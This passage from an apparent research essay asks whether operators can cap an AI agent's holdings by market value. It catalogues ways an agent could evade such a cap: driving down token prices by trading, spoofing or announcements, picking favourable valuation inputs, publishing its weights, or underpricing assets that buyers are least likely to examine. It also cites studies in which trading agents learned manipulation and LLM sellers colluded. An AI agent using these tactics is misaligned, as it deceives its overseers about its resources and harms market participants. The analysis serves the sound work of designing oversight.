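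He found none before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, where an observation is one company in one year. There were 151 more than that, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came from the years up to 2009, and it almost disappeared from 2010 to 2015.

It is tempting to conclude that companies didn't much mind the audit rule, but they may instead have found it expensive to hold their floats down. Suppose a company saves K dollars by staying exempt and pays m dollars for each $1 million by which it lowers its float. If its float would otherwise be x million dollars above the threshold, it will lower it when

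m·x < K, or x < K/m.

Dharmapala estimates that the bunching companies lowered their floats by up to $1.2 million. In this simple model, that means K/m, the ratio of what exemption saves to what removing $1 million of float costs, is 1.2. The bunching would look the same whether exemption saves $60,000 and each $1 million of float costs $50,000 to remove, or exemption saves $1.2 million and each $1 million costs $1 million. Dharmapala makes this point himself, but he still thinks the results cast doubt on claims that the rule was very burdensome, because the accounting studies suggest that managing the float isn't prohibitively expensive.

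The ratio K/m compares the gain from a lower measured value with the cost of producing it, and this comparison also determines whether weak independence holds. Weak independence failed for companies within about $1.2 million of the threshold. But $1.2 million is only 1.6% of the threshold, and both K and m would be different for an AI agent. The $10 million agent's sale of 20,000 tokens lowered its measured total by almost 20%, because the agent held a large amount of a token that hardly anyone traded.

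A company also has reasons to want a high share price, since its managers may own shares and it may need to sell new ones. An agent holding tokens that it doesn't plan to sell or borrow against loses little when their price falls, so evidence from companies may understate how much such an agent would push the price down to stay under a cap.

The modest bunching doesn't contradict what Gao and colleagues found, because Dharmapala's method assumes that the rule does not affect companies far from the threshold. If a company invested less for several years and stayed at $55 million instead of growing to $90 million, it would not appear in the excess just below $75 million.

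### Merger prices and fund prices

Companies must notify the US government before a merger if the deal is worth more than a set amount, so that officials can check whether it would harm competition. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals than expected just below this threshold. These deals tended to include terms that gave the parties more room to assign a low value. After the deals, the buyers and their competitors had higher profit margins and product prices, as one would expect if some of the mergers had reduced competition.

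The excess is about three times the one Dharmapala found below $75 million. The two studies measured different ranges around their thresholds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a larger response to the merger rule makes sense, because a buyer and a seller can agree on a deal's value between themselves, while thousands of investors set a company's share price. An agent that bought things privately would have similar freedom, and even more with assets that have no market price.

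Most evidence about prices on measurement days concerns people who want those prices to be high. Mark Carhart and colleagues found in *Leaning for the Tape* (2002) that American fund managers raised the prices of stocks they already owned by buying more in the last minutes of a quarter. The effect was about 0.5% a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2% for those that held small ones. It was greatest in stocks held by the funds with the most to gain from a good result.

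The inflated fund returns in the previous section could come from managers investing new money, but purchases in the last minutes before a measurement are harder to explain innocently. A capped agent could do the equivalent by selling just before a check. The larger effect for small companies suggests that this would work best with thinly traded assets.

### Programs that learn to move a price

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, built a simulated market with one asset, ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. At the end of each run, the simulation calculated a benchmark, which was the average price of all trades weighted by volume. The ordinary traders cared only about their gains from trading. The manipulator's payoff was

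V + ψβ,

where V is its gain from trading, β is the benchmark and ψ is the size of its outside stake in the benchmark. If ψ is negative, the manipulator profits from a lower benchmark.

The manipulator could trade normally or shift the prices of its offers by one of four amounts. In every setting that Shearer and colleagues tested, it chose to shift them by 2,500, on an asset worth 100,000 on average. It did worse in the market, but its stake in the benchmark more than made up for this. The ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator gave them good prices. People outside the market with the opposite stake in the benchmark lost money.

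In that version, the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategies by hand. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to get more reward. The manipulator again gave up some of its trading gains for a larger gain from the benchmark.

The same formula describes a capped agent. Suppose the agent holds H tokens and would pay μ dollars for one more dollar of room under its cap. Lowering the token's price by $1 frees H dollars of room, so the agent's stake in the price is ψ = −μH. Here, the people the cap is meant to protect have the opposite stake.

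In these experiments, the payoff included the benchmark from the start, and the learning program only had to find a way to move it. The experiments therefore do not show how an agent would come to want a different price. An agent would have a similar incentive only if its cap kept it from something useful to its goal.

### Profiting from price impact alone

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, removed the outside stake. Their trader starts and ends each run with no shares, and the price has no natural tendency to rise or fall. On average, it can make money only through its own effect on the price. In the model, a trade of v shares permanently changes the price by

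θ|v|^δ,

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. The trader also pays a temporary cost that grows with the size of the trade.

If δ were 1, as in Kyle's model, buying and then selling the same number of shares would return the price to where it began, apart from random changes. Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ at 0.1, so doubling the size of a trade increases its lasting effect by only 7%. Ten purchases of one share then raise the price by 10θ, while one sale of ten shares lowers it by about 1.3θ, so the price ends higher although the trader owns no more than before. A capped agent in such a market could do the reverse, selling in small trades and buying back in one large trade, to lower the price of what it owned without reducing its holdings.

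The learning program saw only the time, its holdings and the price, and trained on 500 simulated runs. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a more conventional approach, in which a trader knows the form of the equations, estimates θ, δ and the trading cost from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and calculates a strategy from those estimates. They also calculated a strategy from the true values. The table shows average profits in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money.

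| Volatility | Calculated from true values | Learning program | Estimated from 5,000 orders | Estimated from 500 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 48 | 11 | −4,082 | −5,942 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | 5 | 1 | −2,562 |
| 0.0020 | 23 | 5 | 13 | −1,071 |

At the middle level of volatility, chance could not easily explain the learning program's average profit, but it could explain that of the strategy calculated from the true values. Tsaknaki and colleagues also count the conventional approach with 5,000 orders as profitable there, although only 5% of its 100 repetitions gave a statistically significant result, about as many as chance would produce. With 500 orders, the conventional approach lost money because its estimates were so noisy. For example, it estimated δ as 0.99 and 0.79 at the two higher levels of volatility, instead of 0.1. At the lowest volatility, the conventional approach with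 5,000 orders did better than the learning program but needed ten times as much data.

Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest volatility on Microsoft's shares, so it is the realistic one. At that level, neither the learning program nor the strategy calculated from the true values made a profit distinguishable from luck. The program's profit became detectable only when volatility was more than four-fifths lower.

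The experiment also gave the program a lot of help. During training, its reward rose with purchases at each step until they became too large, and the rules made it sell everything at the end. It learned to buy throughout and sell at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in the reward, the program learned to sell first. The way they wrote the reward therefore determined the direction of trade, and the program itself discovered mainly how much to trade.

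In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) report much larger profits. They put one trained institution in a market with 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after prices have risen. Over 2,000 simulated trading days, the institution went through eight to eleven cycles of pushing the price up and selling, with an average return of 37.7%. It made about as much when the researchers removed particular features of the market, such as the daily limit on price changes.

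The evidence that the square-root law from the previous section makes such cycles possible is weaker than their title suggests. It comes from a simplified set of equations, in which the cycles disappear if impact is linear. Even in the square-root market, an institution with too little money to sustain the cycles could learn to make a profit. The preprint is also inconsistent about linear impact, describing a market of small traders as unconditionally stable in one place and as unstable in another.

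The simulated price also recovers very slowly. It closes about 1% of the gap to its starting value each day, so the gap takes about 69 days to halve, whereas van der Beck and colleagues measured five to ten days. If real prices recover that fast, a manipulator has much less time to profit from moving them, but a capped agent would need to keep the price low only until the check was over.

An agent might also have good reasons to learn how much its trades move prices. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested whether AI investors can adjust for their own price impact in a simulated market based on realistic data. The investors broadly behaved like an ideal investor who knew exactly how the market worked, although in some conditions their results were much worse. An investor normally uses knowledge of its price impact to reduce trading costs, but the same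 knowledge would help it move a price when that was more profitable.

### Orders that never become trades

A trader can also move a price without buying or selling, by posting a large order, letting others react to it and then canceling it. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when a program would learn to spoof without being given spoofing as an option. The program in their model only places ordinary orders, but some sequences of them amount to spoofing.

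Spoofing works because traders respond to the balance of posted buy and sell orders. Cartea and colleagues measured this response for six large companies on the Nasdaq exchange in April 2023. In Apple shares, orders for immediate sale arrived about ten times as often when most posted orders were to sell as when most were to buy. In their model, spoofing was the best strategy for some traders in every stock they checked, depending on how willing the traders were to hold unwanted shares. The result applies to any program that finds the best strategy in the model, but it does not show that real trading programs spoof.

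If prices respond to orders like these, an agent may be able to lower the price without selling much. Its trading losses would then understate how easily it can free room under its cap.

### Traders built on language models

Several agents that hold the same token would all gain from a lower price. Experiments with language models have so far studied groups that want a higher price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports on language models acting as sellers in simulated markets where both buyers and sellers post prices. According to the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude differed between models and changed when the instructions mentioned oversight or urgency.

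Agents may be able to push a price in the same direction without communicating. According to the review, markets can produce sensible prices even when traders make many mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. But copies of one model, or models with similar training data, may all make the same mistake. Similarly, a hundred capped agents might all sell the same token in the week of a check.

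None of these experiments capped a trader's resources by market value, and simulated markets are easier to exploit than real ones. A program in training can go through the same market hundreds of times and lose nothing when it fails. Most of the other traders in these simulations follow simple fixed rules, so they keep responding the same way however often they lose. In a real market, people would change their behaviour or stop trading, and regulators might investigate. Programs can learn to move simulated prices, but this is not evidence that deployed agents move real ones.

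But the simulated learners started out knowing nothing about markets and had to discover everything by trial and error. A language model has already read a great deal about how people manipulate prices, so it might not need to practise, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Moving prices with words

The companies in the audit studies published more bad news when they wanted a lower share price, and an agent could do the same. Suppose the $10 million agent still has its million tokens at $3 each, and one of its announcements lowers the price by 10%. This frees $300,000 under its cap without the agent selling anything. The announcement may still harm the agent in other ways, such as by reducing its customers' trust, but an operator cannot calculate that harm from trading records.

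A true statement can also move the price. If the agent runs a service that accepts the token as payment, it could truthfully announce that the service will stop accepting the token. A rule against lying would not cover this, and a rule against every statement that affects prices would prevent the agent from running an ordinary business.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a program could learn to use words in this way. He replayed real orders from the Nasdaq exchange in a simulated market and added a trader trained with reinforcement learning. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative to sound about the stock. A small language model then wrote a social media post in that tone. Another simulated trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, judged their overall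 mood and traded on it.

The learning trader increased its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts. Its trading was not reliably profitable without them. It made money on average in all nine stocks over the periods on which it trained, but lost money in five of them later the same day.

Byrd acknowledges designing the other trader to be open to influence. The experiment shows that a trading program can learn to exploit a trader who follows the mood on social media, but it doesn't measure how many real traders do this or how far they move prices. The language model wrote the posts but did not choose their mood. The trading program could also bet on a falling price, so in principle it could learn to talk a stock down as well as up.

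TechCrunch and other outlets have covered a case in which a language model's posts may have raised the price of a cryptocurrency. In October 2024, Truth Terminal, an X account with posts written by a language model, began promoting GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency that somebody else had created. People sent some of the token to the account's digital wallet. The following month, GOAT's total market value briefly passed $1 billion. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the posts, because the account had a human supervisor, Andy Ayrey, and many people were promoting the token at the same time.

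## How is a holding valued when it has no market price?

If nobody trades an asset, someone has to calculate its value, which is called mark-to-model valuation. Whoever chooses the inputs can change the result without making a trade, whereas an agent that wants to lower a market price has to trade or influence people who do. An operator that caps everything an agent holds would need mark-to-model valuation often, because an agent may own model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system), private data, unreleased software and access rights, and few of these are ever traded.

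### Three levels of inputs

Accountants have rules for valuing assets without a market price. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, or IFRS 13, defines fair value as the price a holder would receive in an orderly sale on the measurement date. If no such sale is taking place, the accountant imagines one between willing, well-informed and unrelated parties and estimates the price. The standard ranks the inputs to this estimate by how easily an outsider can check them.

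Level 1 inputs are quoted prices for the identical asset in an active market, one with enough trading to supply prices continually. Level 2 inputs are other facts that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar asset, a price from a market with little trading, or an interest rate. Level 3 inputs are unobservable, like the holder's own forecast of income. A valuation is classified by the least observable input that matters to the result, so one important forecast among ten market prices makes the whole figure Level 3.

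Computing credits that trade every day at $1 have a Level 1 price. A used server might have a Level 2 value based on sales of similar machines, and a program that an agent wrote for its own use would be at Level 3. An asset can also move down the ranking. If trading in the agent's token fell so much that the market no longer counted as active, the holder would no longer have to use the quoted price without adjustment.

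Some of the rules would suit a cap. A holder's intentions don't count, so a company that buys a patent only to keep rivals from using it must still value the patent at its most profitable lawful use. Similarly, an agent could not claim a low value for software by saying it planned to leave it idle. When a holder buys an asset at a fair price and later values it with a model, the model must reproduce the purchase price on the day of purchase. This ties the model to a real transaction, but it can't be done for software the agent wrote itself, which has no purchase price.

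The rules still leave the holder a lot of choice. It may start from its own data and must adjust them only if reasonably available information shows that other buyers would use different figures. If several methods give a range of values, it picks the point "most representative of fair value in the circumstances."

Accountants also avoid the hardest cases. IFRS 13 explains how to measure fair value, but other standards specify which assets need it. Under those standards, a company that develops its own software generally records only some of the development cost, or nothing at all. A cap's operator would have to estimate the software's full value.

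### One calculation, several answers

The usual model for an asset that produces income adds up the future income and counts later years for less. Suppose an agent owns a program that should earn C dollars next year, with income growing at a rate g each year after that. A buyer could put the money elsewhere and wants compensation for risk, so it discounts each year's income at a rate r. The value is

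V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

If the income never stops and r is greater than g, this adds up to

V = C/(r − g).

With C = $400,000, a discount rate of 12% and growth of 4%, the program is worth $400,000/0.08, or $5 million. The formula divides by the gap between the two rates, so a modest change in either has a large effect on the value.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Years of income | Value |
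|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | No end | $5.0 million |
| 20% | 4% | No end | $2.5 million |
| 12% | −4% | No end | $2.5 million |
| 12% | 4% | 5 | $1.5 million |
| 20% | −4% | 5 | $1.1 million |

A reasonable person could defend any of these rows. New software is risky, which supports a high discount rate, and a competitor may replace it within five years.

Suppose the agent also has $5 million in cash and computing credits. With the value in the first row, it is exactly at its $10 million limit. If it argues successfully for a discount rate of 20%, it gains $2.5 million of room under the limit and still owns everything it had. The agent in the earlier example had to give up $20,000 to lower the price of its token. Changing a discount rate costs almost nothing, so weak independence fails for nearly any agent that has a use for the room.

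### Weights, data and access

IFRS 13 describes three common approaches to valuation, and they can give very different values for the same model weights. The income approach is the calculation above. The cost approach uses the current cost of replacing what the asset can do. If an agent spent $8 million on training and the same result now costs $2 million, its weights count for $2 million. The market approach uses prices from sales of comparable assets. If a model of similar ability is free to download, a buyer may pay almost nothing for the agent's model, although it is as useful to the agent as before.

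An agent could cause that last result by publishing its own weights. Their sale value would collapse, because nobody pays for what they can download. The agent would lose its advantage over competitors, but it could still run the model with all its abilities. The problem hardly arises with physical property, since someone who gives away a house can no longer live in it.

A set of private medical records may be worth little by itself but a great deal to someone with a model to train on it. Under IFRS 13, if an asset's best use is in combination with other assets, the valuation assumes that the buyer has access to those too. Without that assumption, an agent that held both data and a model could undervalue them by valuing each as if no buyer had the other.

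It is even harder to value rights of access, such as permission to query a hospital's database or a place near the front of a queue for new processors. Many are personal to the holder and can't be sold. An accountant can still value them by assuming a sale, since IFRS 13 does not require the holder to be able to sell on the measurement date. But the standard also lets the accountant consider restrictions on sale or use that would matter to a buyer. An agent that never meant to sell its access could therefore ask for a restrictive contract to get a lower valuation.

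### Marks that flattered the holder

Most documented abuses of this freedom involve people who wanted high values. In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies fail to repay their debts. The press called one of its traders the London Whale. Dealers quoted only a price range for these contracts, offering to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. The office had normally valued its positions near the middle of the range, but as losses grew, its traders chose values closer to whichever end made the losses look smaller.

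The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), as quoted by Insider Monkey, found that the bank's Chief Investment Office had mismarked its portfolio to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of losses. In mid-March, the traders calculated that using the midpoints between bid and ask prices would have added $432 million to a reported loss of $161 million for the year. The bank's controller reviewed the valuations in May and accepted them. In July the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, and the positions eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

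Accounting rules permit some choice of price within the dealers' range, and each small step towards one end can look like judgement. That choice had a large effect on the reported value here because the positions were enormous. An agent could do the reverse and understate the value of a large holding by choosing the lowest price in the range.

The founder of Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York firm, changed the valuation model itself. The firm's two funds claimed about $3 billion in assets. A large part of their holdings was in custom contracts that paid according to how much certain prices moved. Infinity Q told investors that a Bloomberg service valued these contracts independently. But the founder, James Velissaris, secretly altered computer code in the service so that it ignored or changed important terms of the contracts, according to *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer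 Of Infinity Q Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

The two funds sometimes reported very different values for identical contracts, and other values could be right only if volatility were negative, which is impossible. When the funds closed in 2021, the contracts sold for hundreds of millions of dollars less than their stated values. The SEC's *James Velissaris* (2022) puts the overvaluation at more than $1 billion and alleges that Velissaris received over $26 million in profit distributions.

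The sale showed the size of the overvaluation because it produced real prices to compare with the false ones. An agent that undervalues its software and keeps it produces no such prices, and it has no investors who lose money and complain.

We can't tell from two scandals how common this is. Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018), in *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, studied insurers, many of which own the same bond and report their own values for it. They measured how far each insurer's value was above the consensus among the bond's holders.

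Insurers reported higher values when they made the estimates themselves, whatever the level of the inputs. Those with stronger incentives to look financially healthy were more likely to do so. Some publicly traded insurers that inflated values this way labelled the inputs Level 2, which may have made the inflation harder to detect. A label applied by the holder therefore gives an operator limited protection.

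*Third-Party Source Switches* (Koo, Sivaramakrishnan and Zhao, 2023) cites Hanley and colleagues' figures for 2012 to 2014, in which insurers estimated the values of only about 5.6% of securities themselves and relied on outsiders for the rest. An agent could easily have to estimate the values of most of its holdings itself. The method would also fail for such a portfolio because it needs several holders of the same asset, and a particular program may have only one owner.

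The holder's position can affect a valuation even when others hold the same security. *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder* (Berfeld, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared companies' valuations of their own debt with investors' valuations of the same debt. The companies' figures tended to be at the extremes of the range.

### Values kept low for tax

People who owe a tax on their wealth want low valuations, as a capped agent would. Until 2007 Sweden taxed household net wealth above a threshold, in later years at 1.5%. Banks and other institutions reported most assets and debts to the tax agency, while households had to report the rest, including cars. Seim (2017), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, used this division to separate changes in what people owned from changes in what they reported.

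If households had saved less to avoid the tax, the wealth reported by third parties such as banks should have bunched just below the threshold. Seim measured bunching as the number of extra households there, divided by the number he would otherwise expect in a band SEK 5,000 wide. Among households without cars, he estimated an excess of only 0.11 for wealth reported by third parties, with a standard error of 0.06, so chance could explain it. For taxable wealth, which included the households' own adjustments, the excess was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.07.

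The timing also suggests that households changed what they reported rather than what they saved. An early version of the study, *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax* (Seim, 2012), found that bunching appeared as soon as the government moved the threshold and did not systematically increase afterwards. Households would take years to adjust their savings, but they can change what they report immediately.

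Seim also checked what households reported against data that the tax agency didn't have. He estimates that around a third of the overall response to the tax came from people understating their assets. This is compatible with the earlier version's claim that all the bunching came from self-reported items, because households could also adjust their debts or leave out assets that he couldn't check.

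The bunching involved small sums. In a simple model, an excess of 0.57 means that households lowered their figures by up to SEK 2,850 to reach the threshold, which was SEK 1.5 million for a single person in 2006. The tax on SEK 2,850 was about SEK 43. A cap prohibits everything above the limit instead of taking 1.5% of it, so an agent could have far more to gain. But leaving a car off a form is simpler than defending a low or high discount rate to an expert, and the Swedish evidence is mostly about such omissions.

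Swiss taxpayers responded much more strongly. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Marius Brülhart, Gruber, Krapf and Schmidheiny, 2022) found that a cut of one percentage point in the wealth tax raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. In Switzerland, banks don't report customers' financial wealth to the tax authorities. People moving house explained 24% of the effect and rising house prices 20%. Changes in saving seemed to explain little of the rest, which suggests a lot of evasion.

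Even good third-party records don't guarantee that people report their wealth honestly. In 1994, Sweden stopped requiring people below the wealth tax threshold to state their wealth. *Wealth Tax Enforcement in Sweden* (Saez and Seim, 2025) finds that the number of taxpayers just above the threshold then fell by about half, although the wealth recorded by third parties hardly changed. In 1997, the tax agency began printing its own figures on the returns of people whose recorded wealth exceeded the threshold, and the number just above it doubled.

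Saez and Seim suggest that people who would leave a box blank were reluctant to write a false number. The agency also could not reliably start an audit automatically when its records contradicted a return. France relaxed its disclosure rules too, and Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2026) found that reported wealth then grew 20% more slowly each year among affected taxpayers. That response was ten times as large as the one to changes in tax rates at the thresholds.

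An operator could copy the Swedish remedy by filling in a value for each holding and requiring the agent to contest any value it wants changed. We don't know whether an AI agent would share people's reluctance to enter a false figure. The operator would also have to know that each holding existed, and bank records don't list an agent's private software.

### Outside valuers

Taking the valuation away from the agent may help, but it may not be enough. Hanley and colleagues found that insurers' own estimates were higher than those from outsiders, which gives some support for outside valuation. But Infinity Q had an outside pricing service, an outside auditor and an internal valuation committee, and the SEC later accused a portfolio manager on that committee of failing to respond properly to repeated warning signs.

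The auditor made its own calculations, but Velissaris gave it altered copies of the contracts, so it put false terms into its model and confirmed his figures. If the auditor had got the contracts directly from the banks on the other side, it could have seen the real terms. An outside valuer needs information that the holder can't edit.

For an agent's software, that would mean testing the program. The agent wrote it and may be the only one who knows how to get good results from it. The agent could supply poor instructions or withhold a tool the program needs, and even an honest, competent test would then lead the valuer to record a low value.

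Valuers can also disagree in good faith. Koo and colleagues, who studied insurers that switched from one outside valuation source to another, note that estimates diverge more for thinly traded securities, which gives managers more discretion over whose figures to use. A capped agent would have an incentive to switch to the valuer with the lowest figure, so the operator should choose and pay the valuer.

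Auditors may not catch every error even when they try. The accounting researcher Sarah Stuber notes that significant errors remain in insurers' audited portfolios, although auditors have reason to query values that outside prices don't support. A unique program has no outside prices to check against, so a second valuer could only make another set of assumptions.

### Prescribed formulas

An operator could choose the valuation model in advance and give the agent no say in it. Chaudhary (2026) points out that financial regulators already prescribe or approve many of the models behind their requirements for banks and insurers. If the operator fixes the discount rate, growth rate and number of years, an agent can no longer halve a valuation by arguing for different ones.

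The formula still depends on an income figure, which the agent can control. A program that an agent uses privately earns nothing from customers, so a formula based on past sales values it at zero. If the operator uses development cost instead, a cheap program that turns out to be extremely useful gets a very low value.

Sweden's wealth tax also prescribed values, many of them low. Saez and Seim report that listed shares counted at 80% of their market price. Until 1990, private businesses counted at 30% of net book value, which is the value of a company's assets in its accounts minus its debts. Official property values lagged behind the market because the government updated them only every few years.

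With those weights, an agent with a $10 million cap could either hold $12.5 million in listed shares or own private businesses with a book value of $33 million. The real value of those businesses might be much higher, because accounts leave out most of the software a company writes for itself. The agent could put its best software into such a company, and the formula would undervalue the company without the agent falsifying anything.

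Taxpayers can respond to reliable valuations by moving their wealth elsewhere. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023) studied a wealth tax cut by one municipality in Norway, where third parties report what people own. There was little bunching, but average taxable wealth rose by 66.6% for a cut of one percentage point, largely because wealthy people moved in from other parts of the country. An agent under a strict formula would likewise have a reason to leave its software with a partner whose holdings the operator doesn't count.

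### Taking the highest plausible value

An operator who can't tell which valuation is right could use the highest one that is plausible. Let M be the set of models the operator accepts as plausible, where different inputs count as different models, and let vₘ(x) be the value of holding x under model m. The operator counts

U(x) = max vₘ(x), over all m in M.

If M contains the true model, or any model that gives at least the true value of x, then U(x) is at least the true value. If this holds for every holding, the sum of U(x) over all holdings is at least the true total, so keeping that sum within the limit B keeps the true total within B.

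The agent gains nothing by arguing for a 20% discount rate over a 12% one when the operator uses whichever gives the higher value. To get a lower value, the agent has to supply evidence that rules out the models that give higher ones. It will supply only the evidence that helps it, but the burden of proof is on the agent, which knows the most about the asset.

The guarantee fails if every model in M undervalues the holding. Suppose the operator's models value the program at between $1.1 million and $5 million, and the program then designs a drug worth $200 million. The cap has allowed a holding worth twenty times its limit. The agent may have known what the program could do long before the operator did, and it had no reason to tell the operator.

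Adding more optimistic models makes this less likely, but the income formula's value increases without limit as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. For the program that earns $400,000, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 6% give $20 million, while growth of 7% gives $40 million. The upper bound therefore depends mostly on the highest growth rate the operator accepts.

The total can also become far too high if the operator takes the maximum for each holding separately. Suppose an agent has ten programs competing for the same customers. Any one of them might be worth $5 million, but only if the other nine fail. The separate maximums add up to $50 million, although the ten together can't be worth more than $5 million. It is more accurate to apply each model to the whole portfolio and then take the highest total:

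max over m of Σ vₘ(xᵢ) ≤ Σ max over m of vₘ(xᵢ).

This total is still safe if M contains the true model for the whole portfolio. But the operator now has to know which holdings compete with each other, and the agent benefits from describing them all as competing.

Even a carefully chosen bound may leave an agent unable to do its job. If the agent needs the program and the bound on the program's value is $20 million, the program alone puts the agent over a $10 million cap. The operator could raise the cap to $25 million, but the agent could then give up the program and hold $25 million in cash and computing. If the operator instead exempts the program and keeps the $10 million cap, the agent can spend its computing credits on improving the program, and the improvements won't count towards the cap.

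## Can a duty to sell keep self-declared values truthful?

An operator who can't value an agent's software could let the agent declare a value for each of its assets, on condition that it sells any asset to anyone who pays the declared value. The declared values must add up to no more than the cap. *Audits, Markets, and Patents*, an essay on self-assessed taxes, calls this a market test, as opposed to an audit by officials. The test relies on someone other than the operator knowing what each asset is worth.

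The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the idea for property taxes at a conference in Santiago in 1962. In *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, Harberger (1965) suggested that owners publicly declare what their property is worth and be required to sell to any bidder who offers, say, 20% more. He called the scheme "self-enforcing" and thought it left no scope for corruption. He noted that lawyers disliked forcing people to sell, but said an owner who had declared an honest price should be glad to get 20% more.

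Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, revived the tax and proposed extending it to almost all property. They worry mainly about owners who hold out for too high a price and so keep assets from people who would use them better. A capped agent instead wants to declare the lowest values it can, and the duty to sell is what makes that risky.

### What an understatement costs

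Suppose an agent with a $10 million cap has $5 million in cash and computing credits. It also owns a unique digital token that entitles its owner to the fees from a payment network, and outsiders would pay $20 million for it. The agent declares the token at $5 million, so its declared total is $10 million. Anyone who knows what the token is worth can buy it for $5 million and make $15 million. After the sale, the agent has $10 million in cash and credits, so its declared total is correct.

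In general, let dᵢ be the declared value of asset i and wᵢ the most that any outsider would pay for it. If buyers find every bargain, the agent loses each asset for which dᵢ < wᵢ. It can therefore keep everything only if

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ B.

With perfect buyers, the cap limits what outsiders would pay for the agent's holdings, whatever the agent declares. Harberger's 20% margin would loosen the cap slightly. An agent could safely declare $10 million for holdings worth $12 million, because a buyer would have to pay the declared value plus 20%, which is $12 million.

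The forced sale is a weaker deterrent than the $15 million loss suggests, because it only brings the agent down to the limit it should have kept. If the agent would otherwise have had to give the excess away, it risks nothing by declaring the token at $5 million and hoping nobody notices. It loses something only if it had a better use for the $15 million, such as paying it to its owner or spending it on research. If it had no better use, the operator would need to add a penalty to deter it.

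### Why a cap differs from a tax

Real buyers don't find every bargain. Let v be what an asset is worth to its owner and q(d) the chance that somebody buys it this year at a declared value of d. This chance normally falls as d rises. With a tax at rate t, the owner's expected result is

v − q(d)(v − d) − td.

The middle term is the expected loss from a forced sale. The owner does best where

q(d) − q′(d)(v − d) = t,

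where q′(d) is the change in the chance of a sale for each extra dollar declared. If t equals q(v), the chance of a sale at the true value, the solution is d = v and the owner tells the truth. In Posner and Weyl's example, both rates are 30%. An owner who declares $1,000 too much gains an average of $300 from possible sales and pays $300 more in tax, while declaring too little also risks losing the asset for less than it is worth. If the tax rate is higher than the chance of a sale, the owner understates.

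A cap has no tax rate for the operator to set. The agent instead divides B dollars of declared value among its assets, and does best where

qᵢ(dᵢ) − qᵢ′(dᵢ)(vᵢ − dᵢ) = μ

for every asset whose declared value it can adjust. As before, μ is what the agent would pay for one more dollar of room under the cap. It takes the place of the tax rate, but it depends on the agent's plans, so the operator cannot match it to the chance of a sale.

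A taxpayer can protect everything by declaring high values and paying more tax, whereas an agent over its cap has to underprice something to keep all its assets. Suppose an agent with a $10 million cap has $5 million in cash, ordinary tokens worth $5 million and software worth $5 million. It must understate their value by $5 million. If it underprices the tokens, someone will buy them within minutes. If it declares the software at almost nothing, and there is a 2% chance each year that a buyer finds out what the software can do, the expected loss is about $100,000 a year. The agent will therefore underprice the asset that buyers are least likely to investigate, which here is the software.

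Posner and Weyl cite an estimate that about 7% of business assets change hands each year. If the unique token attracted buyers at that rate, understating its value by $15 million would cost the agent an average of $1.05 million in the first year, or seven cents for each dollar of room under the cap. An underpriced token should attract buyers faster, but only if they recognize that it is underpriced.

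Auctions could replace the declarations. *Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) analyses Harberger's tax mathematically, and *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) proposes an auction-based version for public resources such as radio frequencies. In each period the government takes back a fraction τ of a licence, and the holder bids against others for the whole licence. If the holder bids the most, it keeps the licence and pays τ times the highest rival bid. If a rival wins, the rival pays the second-highest bid, and the holder receives 1 − τ of that payment.

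An operator could count each asset at the highest rival bid. An agent could not change the measured value of an asset it kept by bidding less, so this measure comes closer to strong independence than a self-declared value does. But if nobody else bids, the measured value is zero. The auctions also discourage investment. Suppose an improvement would add $100 to a licence's value for any user. With τ at 10%, the licence holder in Weyl and Zhang's model makes the improvement only if it costs less than $90.

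### Denmark, Athens and Taiwan

The Danish crown charged a toll on ships passing through the Øresund, the strait between the Baltic and the North Sea. According to the Bahraini news site GDN Online, captains had to declare the value of their cargo, and if the Danes suspected the value was too low, they could buy the whole cargo at that price. The toll supplied two-thirds of the kingdom's income in the 16th and 17th centuries. *A Harberger Tax on Patents*, in the economics newsletter Arpitrage, cites the toll as evidence that self-assessment can work in practice and suggests applying self-assessment to inventions.

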